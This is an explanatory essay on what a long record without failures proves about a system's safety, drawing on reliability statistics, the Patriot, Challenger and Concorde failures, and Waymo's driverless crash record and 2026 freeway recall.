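Let λ be the system's unknown failure rate. If we knew λ, the chance of surviving *t* hours would be e^(−λ*t*). Since we don't, we start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible. A system with rate λ had a chance of e^(−λ*t*₀) of getting through the test, so after the test we weight each value of λ by that amount. Multiplying the weights by *t*₀ makes them add up to one, as probabilities must. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then the average of e^(−λ*t*) over all values of λ, using those weights:

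∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. The same reasoning works with miles, so a fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving the next 275 million without one. Its chance of driving the next 2.75 billion without one is one in eleven.

This is consistent with the 95% confidence of the rule of three. The same weights give a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/*t*₀, but many rates below that limit are still high enough to make a failure likely over the next *t*₀ hours. At a rate of 2/*t*₀, for example, the system has an 86% chance of failing in that time.

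The weak point is the starting assumption, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call rather unrealistic. Treating all rates as equally plausible means giving the range from 1,000 to 1,001 failures an hour the same probability as the range from zero to one. If we start with a common alternative that favours low rates, their general formula gives a chance of about 71% instead of 50%. The exact figure of one half therefore isn't very reliable, but the conclusion that a clean record supports predictions only over a similar length of time seems sound for someone who starts with little knowledge.

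Prior knowledge about a system can justify more confidence in it than a test alone. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer would have to believe to give a system a 50% chance of surviving a million hours after it had run for only 1,000 without failing. In one of their examples, the observer would already have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points.

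Zhao and colleagues apply a more cautious version of this reasoning to cars. An assessor who is 90% sure before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. So other evidence, such as design checks, can replace a lot of driving if it justifies high confidence before road testing.

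Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and held that its basic message was still valid. They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability that anyone can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the simulation and the program that checks the answers might themselves be wrong.

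### What the arithmetic assumes

The simple mileage calculations depend on four assumptions, and if any of them is false, a long clean record can hide a fault.

A constant failure rate means that every mile has the same chance of a death. In reality, an icy road at night is more dangerous than a dry one at noon, but testers can use an average rate if the mix of conditions stays the same. If the rate changes over time, as it might when sensors age, they have to measure it separately for each period, which Butler and Finelli note takes even more testing.

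Miles are independent if what happens in one doesn't affect the chance of a death in any other. When 100 cars with the same software pass the same badly marked junction on the same morning, they are to some extent repeating one test, so their miles aren't fully independent. Salako and Muhammad say that independence between successive decisions by a car's safety monitor is "only approximate, at best".

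Counting miles this way assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. Koopman warns that every software update, which may come weekly, could invalidate the earlier experience. If a company restarted its count every week, the fleet of 100 cars would never get past about 420,000 miles. Restarting that often is probably too strict, because most updates change little and many make the car safer. But a company that never restarts its count assumes that no update introduced a dangerous fault.

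Judging the car by its test miles assumes that it will meet the same roads, weather and traffic, in the same proportions, as before. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a small doubt about this adds. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city that satisfied the confident assessor, and its maker wants to move it to another. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million.

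## How can a long trouble-free record hide a way of failing?

A hidden failure mode is already present in a machine, but tests and use haven't yet revealed it. Some stay hidden because they are rare. Others are common under conditions that testers never create. Still others have already caused damage that people mistook for good news.

### A thousand rare faults

Suppose engineers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If fault *i* strikes at a rate *r*ᵢ, the chance that it stays hidden over an exposure *T* is e^(−*r*ᵢ*T*), just like the chance of driving a given distance without a death. Only faults that are still hidden can cause trouble later, so the failure rate to expect after the test is the sum, over all the faults, of:

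*r*ᵢ · e^(−*r*ᵢ*T*)

None of these terms can be large. If a fault causes failures often, testers have almost certainly found it, and if it causes them very rarely, it adds little to the total. The worst case is a fault that causes a failure once per *T* on average, which contributes 1/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718. A machine that started with *N* faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most *N*/(e*T*), as Bishop and Bloomfield showed in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. With 100 faults and 10 million test miles, that is at most about one failure per 270,000 miles.

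The formula requires an estimate of how many faults there are, but not of how often each one causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield checked it against an experiment with 31 known faults, and most of the times between failures were longer than the formula's minimum average. The formula is usually too pessimistic because it assumes that every fault has the worst possible rate. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, it overstates the failure rate by a factor of about four. Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

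How much testing and repair improve a car's safety depends heavily on how many faults it has. Suppose one car has a single fault that causes a failure once per million miles, and another has 1,000 faults that each cause one once per billion miles. Both cars fail once per million miles on average, and both have a 90% chance of driving their first 100,000 miles without trouble. After 10 million miles of testing and repair, the first car's fault is almost certainly gone, and the car's expected failure rate is one per 22 billion miles. The second car has failed about ten times, and its engineers have repaired about ten of its 1,000 faults, so it still fails once every 1.01 million miles. Even a billion miles of testing would improve this only to once every 2.7 million.

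Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks self-driving cars may be like the car with 1,000 faults. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he considered a car that could meet 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. A billion test miles would reveal 1% of them. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because very rare events together make up a large share of the total. Koopman put a question mark after the term on his slide. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded only that a heavy tail could defeat the process of driving a car until it fails and then fixing the fault.

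Koopman's later examples make the idea more plausible. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop for both, but at the roadworks it should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The person, the pole and the sign are all ordinary, and only the combination is difficult. A hundred ordinary things can combine into 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

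However, the formula counts faults, and repairing one fault may correct a car's behaviour in thousands of situations, as when engineers teach it to tell a fixed pole from a hand-held one. Koopman's calculation assumes that each surprise needs its own repair, which is probably too pessimistic for software that generalises well. Still, the military command system that Littlewood and Strigini described suggests that faults can be numerous. Its testing time reached 70 times the expected wait for the next failure. If Bishop and Bloomfield's assumptions hold, this ratio can't exceed *N*/e, where *N* is the initial number of faults, so the system must have started with at least about 190.

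Repairs can also fail. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before engineers manage to correct it, the limit becomes *d* times as high. Koopman cites a school district's failed attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that when one large learned model does all the driving, it's hard to work out which new training data would correct a recurring mistake.

### Faults that need time to build up

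A fault that is certain to cause a failure after enough hours of continuous running can also stay hidden if nobody runs the machine for that long. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the system calculated time.

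After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would be next. The radar then looked only in that area, called the range gate. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer lost some precision when it converted the count to seconds, because it stored numbers in only 24 bits. The resulting time was wrong by about one part in a million, so the error grew the longer the system ran without a restart.

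| Hours since restart | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the Scud would be outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Patriot's designers had expected it to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving. A thousand eight-hour sessions would have added up to 8,000 hours without this fault making the system lose a single target, while one 100-hour session would have exposed it. Total hours are therefore the wrong measure of exposure for such a fault. The Army also modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required a shutdown of at least an hour or two. Since a restart set the clock back to zero, these updates may have helped hide the problem.

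The Israeli army noticed it because its commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but didn't use them because they feared the recorders might cause a shutdown. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the system would lose its target. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented this. Army officials didn't calculate the 20-hour limit, and they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

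Boeing found a similar fault in its 787 airliner through laboratory testing. Each of the aircraft's main generators has a control unit with a software counter, which overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and made the unit shut itself down. The counter was probably a signed 32-bit number that increased by one every hundredth of a second, since such a counter overflows after 248.55 days. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2015). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this rule with a requirement to install new software.

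An airline that happened to cut the power to its 787s every few months could have flown them for decades without triggering the fault, and might then have triggered it within a year of changing its maintenance schedule.

### Warnings that people read as successes

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters.

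NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one of them 0.053 inches deep. Later flights also damaged rings, and the two organisations responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*.

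Officials even claimed a safety factor of three, because the erosion on one flight had gone only a third as deep as the rings could stand in an experiment. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to this use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. He argued that nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, so nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one.

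The flights without damage also contained useful evidence, but managers left it out. On the night before the launch, they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit and showed no clear pattern. Across all the flights, damage was strongly linked to cold. The rings were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. Challenger took off in air at 36 degrees, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

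Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The record of 24 safe flights was little help in choosing between these estimates, because a shuttle with the engineers' failure rate would complete that many about 79% of the time. Feynman relied instead on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in about 2,900 flights. He thought special care might reduce the rate to slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions, and two of them, about one in 68, ended in the loss of the vehicle.

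A record can also look clean because people have changed what they count as a failure. Inspectors found cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines, and the FAA would have called those cracks failures. NASA argued that only a completely broken blade should count, since a crack would grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch it between flights. Feynman noted that no engine had failed by that definition. He accepted that NASA might be right, but asked how well anyone knew that the cracks always grew slowly.

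The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch decision believing it was a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls choosing the three most controversial apparent rule violations and finding that all of them complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake. She calls the process behind it the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept departures from how the design was meant to work. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers tried one fix after another, and the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning.

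Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found Vaughan's account mostly persuasive but thought it partly assumed what it had to prove. People can follow the rules and still know that they are taking an unacceptable risk. He also pointed out that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than she suggests. The commission's evidence partly supports this objection. In October 1985, a Thiokol manager named Ebeling began a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!", and he later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem.

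So at least some people at Thiokol had not come to see the damage as normal. But Vaughan still seems right that past flights reassured the people who approved the next one. Thiokol had even asked NASA to stop tracking the problem, and on 23 January, five days before the launch, NASA's problem reports listed it as closed. Two NASA managers later testified that this entry was an error.

### Twenty-four years of Concorde

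Concorde, the supersonic airliner, carried passengers from January 1976 without a fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when one crashed just after leaving Paris and killed 113 people. The crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero to about 12 per million flights, compared with around one per million for ordinary jets. Concorde went from one of the safest airliners in the accident statistics to one of the most dangerous, although its design had not changed.

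Both rankings were based on very few flights. Concorde's small fleet had made only about 80,000 in 24 years, a number the world's Boeing 737s now make within a week. By the rule of three, 80,000 flights without a fatal accident show with 95% confidence only that the fatal accident rate is below 37 per million flights. Concorde could have been 30 times as dangerous as an ordinary jet and still have had a fair chance of a clean record over that many flights.

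Concorde's fatal accident rate was still uncertain after the crash. One fatal accident in 80,000 flights gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 70 per million flights. An aircraft with the ordinary rate would have had about an 8% chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights, so the crash was some evidence, but not proof, that Concorde was more dangerous than other airliners.

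Concorde's history of tyre failures was a better guide to its safety than its count of fatal accidents. In 1979, debris from burst tyres punctured the fuel tanks of a Concorde leaving Washington. The aircraft landed safely, so the incident didn't affect the count. In the 2000 crash, a tyre burst on a strip of metal on the runway, and debris from it struck the wing, where a fuel tank ruptured and the fuel caught fire.

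### Old miles and new software

A long trouble-free record can lose much of its value as evidence when the machine or its surroundings change. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with several modes of use, each of which can activate different faults. When people first use a new mode, the program has effectively no relevant track record, however long they have used the others. They saw signs of this in records of telephone switching equipment. After long use, the equipment sometimes began to fail more often again, apparently because phone companies had installed it at new sites, where different settings or patterns of use activated new faults.

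The Patriot had gone through a similar change. Its designers built it for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In the Gulf War it faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour, which made the same clock error more serious. It also usually operated from permanent positions, which gave the error time to grow.

A software update has a similar effect on a car, and the *N*/(e*T*) formula gives a rough idea of how large it is. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles, but an update a million miles ago introduced one new fault. Each older fault that is still hidden adds at most one failure per 544 million miles to the expected rate. The new fault may add up to one per 2.7 million miles, as much as 200 old ones. If the company then leaves the software alone for another 200 million miles, the most the new fault can add falls to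 about twice the most an old one can.

On this reasoning, the earlier evidence still counts after an update, but the part of the software that the update affects has very little evidence behind it. It is hard to know how large that part is. If a programmer edits one function and nothing else depends on it, the miles driven before the edit are still evidence about the rest of the software. But when a company retrains a neural network, every behaviour of the car may change slightly, including its response to situations it used to handle well.

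The roads also change without any action by the company. Koopman lists continual changes in the operating environment as one reason past experience may stop being valid. For example, if a new type of electric scooter becomes popular, a car that has driven millions of miles in the same city may have almost never encountered one.

### One program in a thousand cars

A programmer's mistake is in every car that runs the program, whereas a human driver who misjudges a bend doesn't make other drivers more likely to do the same. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that automation has moved human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, where programmers make mistakes that are harder to deal with because they are latent. Its examples include a Cruise robotaxi that drove into the back of a bus in March 2023.

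A common-cause failure is one in which a single cause makes several components or vehicles fail together. A fleet vulnerable to such failures can look safe for a long time even though it is dangerous. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about one fails each day, and after 100 days the company has seen about 100 failures. If instead a single cause makes all 1,000 fail on the same day, the average number of failures is the same, but the company has about a 90% chance of seeing none in 100 days.

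Miles driven are a poor measure of a fleet's exposure to events that affect many cars at once. A fleet of 1,000 cars in one city, each driving 50,000 miles a year, covers 100 million miles in two years. If a citywide power cut happens once every five years on average, the fleet has a 67% chance of driving those miles without experiencing one. Adding another 1,000 cars in the same city would double the miles without exposing the fleet to any more power cuts. Operating in ten cities would help much more, if their power cuts are unrelated.

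Backups that share a design can also fail together from a single cause. The 787 had four main generator control units, but if mechanics switched them on at the same time, all four would shut down together after 248 days. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

Shared software is an advantage for other kinds of fault. If one car in a fleet of 1,000 mishandles a mattress on the road, engineers can correct the program for all of them. It makes sense to add up the whole fleet's miles when looking for faults triggered by individual situations, because any car can expose the same faults. But 1,000 cars may provide little more evidence than one about faults triggered by a date, a faulty map update or a network outage.

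### The people who catch the mistakes

Human drivers who correct a car's mistakes, as Tesla drivers do, can also make the car's crash record look good. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and an attentive driver corrects 99 out of 100 of them before anything happens. The car crashes once per million miles. If the maker removes the driver and changes nothing else, the car will crash 100 times as often.

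A company can count the safety driver's corrections as well as the crashes, and simulate what would have happened without each correction. This is much better evidence than the crash record alone, but drivers make some corrections only out of caution, and they may overlook a mistake that does no harm. Koopman doubts that a safety driver can always react in time, for example if the car suddenly turns left into oncoming traffic.

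A driver does more than correct the steering. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that the terms in industry safety standards rest on assumptions from human-supervised vehicles, and that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. For instance, a driver who smells smoke will stop and get the passengers out, even though no one listed this as a function of the car.

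In his essay on edge cases, Koopman describes current robotaxi services as a hybrid of computer and human. The cars have no driver, but they contact a remote assistant when they can't determine with enough confidence whether, for example, a traffic light is red. The assistant needs to understand the scene, have enough time and control to help, and give the right answer. If the assistant is wrong about the light, the car probably has no way to detect the error.

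The record of driverless miles measures the service passengers use, because they get the same combination of software and assistants that produced it. But the record may no longer apply if the company doubles its fleet without hiring more assistants, or if a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once.

Requests for help are also an imperfect measure of how often the software has trouble. Koopman notes that learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and a car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help. A fall in requests may mean that the software has become more capable or that it has become worse at detecting situations it can't handle.

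### When a clean record deserves trust

A clean record is most convincing when the design has stayed the same, people have used it in varied conditions, and the units can fail independently. Bishop and Bloomfield think their assumptions are most likely to hold for "simple, mass-produced software items" that are easy to diagnose and correct and that people use in many different applications.

The switch in an electric kettle comes close to this. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million kettles with the same switch, and each boils 1,000 times a year in kitchens with different water, temperatures and owners. If no switch sticks in the first year, the manufacturer has evidence from a billion boils. Even if the design has ten hidden faults, the formula gives an expected failure rate of at most one per 270 million boils. This would be strong evidence about new kettles, but none of them is more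 than a year old, so they could all have a spring that weakens after five years.

A self-driving fleet is further from meeting these conditions, but its operator can bring it closer by leaving one version of the software in place for longer and testing the cars in different cities and seasons. The operator can also run some cars for weeks without a restart, which would expose a fault like the Patriot's far sooner than millions of short trips would. The cars will still share one program, so the operator also needs to keep a separate count of the power cuts, storms and network failures the fleet has been through.

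## What have hundreds of millions of driverless miles shown, and what did they miss?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless taxis injure people far less often than human drivers do. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, enough to compare injury rates but too few to compare death rates. We can also learn almost nothing from this record about safety on freeways, where California banned the cars in November.

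### From demonstration to service

In 1995, two Carnegie Mellon researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the pedals and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a desert race for vehicles with nobody on board, and none got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile race. In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in one of Google's self-driving cars.

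Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, starting in Phoenix, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, an American insurance industry institute. The service reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Tesla's self-driving software for five years, calls the work of turning a demonstration into a product a "march of nines". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. This is a rule of thumb from experience, and even if it holds for the engineering, the testing needed grows tenfold with each nine. By the rule of three,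 a team needs about 30,000 miles without a failure to show that its car fails less than once in 10,000 miles, and about 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise also carried paying passengers, but didn't last. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but hit her too. After it stopped, its software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, which is sensible after most collisions. But the woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 6 metres.

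Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without a repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver. Even at a rate of one such collision every 10 million miles, a fleet would have a 61% chance of driving 5 million miles without one. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and officials accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

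### Waymo against human drivers

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its crashes and the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The version with data through June 2026 covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows its main results, with crash counts calculated from the published rates and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
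|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals here come from a similar calculation, which treats the human rate as exactly known. If a fleet has three serious crashes, the expected number over that distance could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the 58 expected from human drivers.

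Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there.

NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 100 took place for every 68 recorded. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those two comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

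The benchmark for human drivers counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts how often its own cars crash, so the benchmark has to count human drivers' cars the same way. Nationally, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to human drivers as it should.

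For the comparison, Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records leave out such vehicles too. This is a fair match, but the comparison would miss a collision between two other drivers swerving around a stalled robotaxi.

The confidence intervals account for chance, but not for errors in the benchmark. Still, Waymo's cars would be no better than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes only if the benchmark were more than five times too high, which seems very unlikely. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan, who thinks the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions.

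IIHS reached a similar result about injuries by a different method. Its researchers took the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed hundreds of duplicates, and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met this standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. Smart Cities Dive reports the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

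### Can we tell yet whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people?

At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the fallen rider.

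At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Two deaths is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.7, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a twelfth of the national rate to more than double it. A fleet with exactly the national death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 43% of the time.

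The national rate isn't an ideal benchmark, since it includes rural roads and freeways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. But even if a better benchmark gave six expected deaths instead of three, a fleet that matched it would have a 6% chance of two or fewer deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

Other drivers seem to have caused both crashes, but it would be unfair to discount such cases only for Waymo, because the human figures also include people who were hit while sitting at a red light.

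Deaths may not fall as fast as injuries. If both fatal crashes are among the three serious ones in Waymo's figures, two of its three serious crashes were fatal, a far higher share than is typical of human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but one reason might be that Waymo's cars avoid nearly all the serious crashes they could cause and can do little about a speeding driver behind them.

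### Criticisms of the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark is an average that includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while texting. IIHS president David Harkey named impairment and drowsiness among the human weaknesses behind his institute's results. A sober, attentive driver might reasonably ask whether a robotaxi drives better than they do, rather than better than this average.

Waymo replies that it wants to measure how its service changes the current level of safety, which includes drunk drivers. Comparing its cars with sober drivers would also require knowing how many miles sober people drive, and there is little data on that. The reply is reasonable for public health, but it doesn't tell attentive drivers whether Waymo is safer than they are. Compared with a driver who had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would still be large, at 64% instead of 82%.

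For individual crashes, Waymo can compare its car with a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired driver. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB, which is investigating. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that its model driver would have hit the child at about 14. The comparison is useful evidence about one crash, but Waymo built the model, and the result doesn't show how often attentive drivers end up in such situations.

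Human drivers in the benchmark also drive older cars on average. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. Newer safety features therefore explain little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

Location matters much more. The table gives Waymo's comparison of injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's separate result for all crashes people would normally report to the police.

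| Area | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction in injury crashes | IIHS: reduction in all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 | 84% | 4% increase |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 | 87% | not included |

Waymo's crash rate varies little between cities, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in some cities as in others. San Francisco is the most favourable city for Waymo in the company's own comparison but one of the least favourable in IIHS's. Both could be right, because the two studies count different kinds of crash over different periods, and IIHS had little data from Austin. But San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and 59% of the injury crashes the company says it avoided. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury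 crashes falls from 82% to 73%. That is still a clear improvement, but the exact figure looks less certain than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

In a September 2026 statement, Waymo claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Nobody can identify or count these people, so the number is the benchmark's estimate minus the crashes that took place. Any error in the benchmark carries over to that number.

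Waymo's comparison with human drivers accounts for the streets they drive on better than for the conditions. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo's mileage data for human drivers are annual averages, so it can't adjust for the time of day. Its current cities get little snow, so the comparison doesn't cover how Waymo or human drivers handle it. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads. The figures are good evidence about the safety of Waymo's current service, but much weaker evidence about how safely the same software would drive through a Minnesota winter.

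Some critics suspect that Waymo has fewer injuries because its cars often travel empty between passengers. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy even in empty cars. This reply is convincing because empty cars would reduce injuries but not airbag deployments, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

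A harder problem is that the headline figure averages over many software versions. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 17 million a month. If a bad update doubled their rate of injury crashes for a month, they would have about 23 instead of 12, but the overall reduction would only fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo is right that dividing the miles into smaller groups would reduce the statistical power of the comparison, but the combined figure can't show whether the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

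Raw crash counts are misleading in the other direction because they don't account for miles driven. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes reported in California that year by 19 November, but doesn't give the mileage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

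In IIHS's data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, which addresses an older worry that cautious driverless cars would brake without warning and cause other drivers to hit them. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did. Front-to-rear collisions still make up nearly half of the company's remaining injury crashes. But at intersections it had 15 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 404.

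### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis began using California's freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Within a few months they were driving into construction zones.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, according to the company's filing to regulators, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Five other Waymo cars did the same on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee met and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

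On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his Waymo sped up in a construction zone that month while police pursued it, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die. The car eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

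Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. A recall of a robotaxi fleet usually means a software update, because the company owns all the cars. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Installation began on 16 June, and cars started returning to freeways on 25 June. However, Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, dates the Bay Area return to around the end of July.

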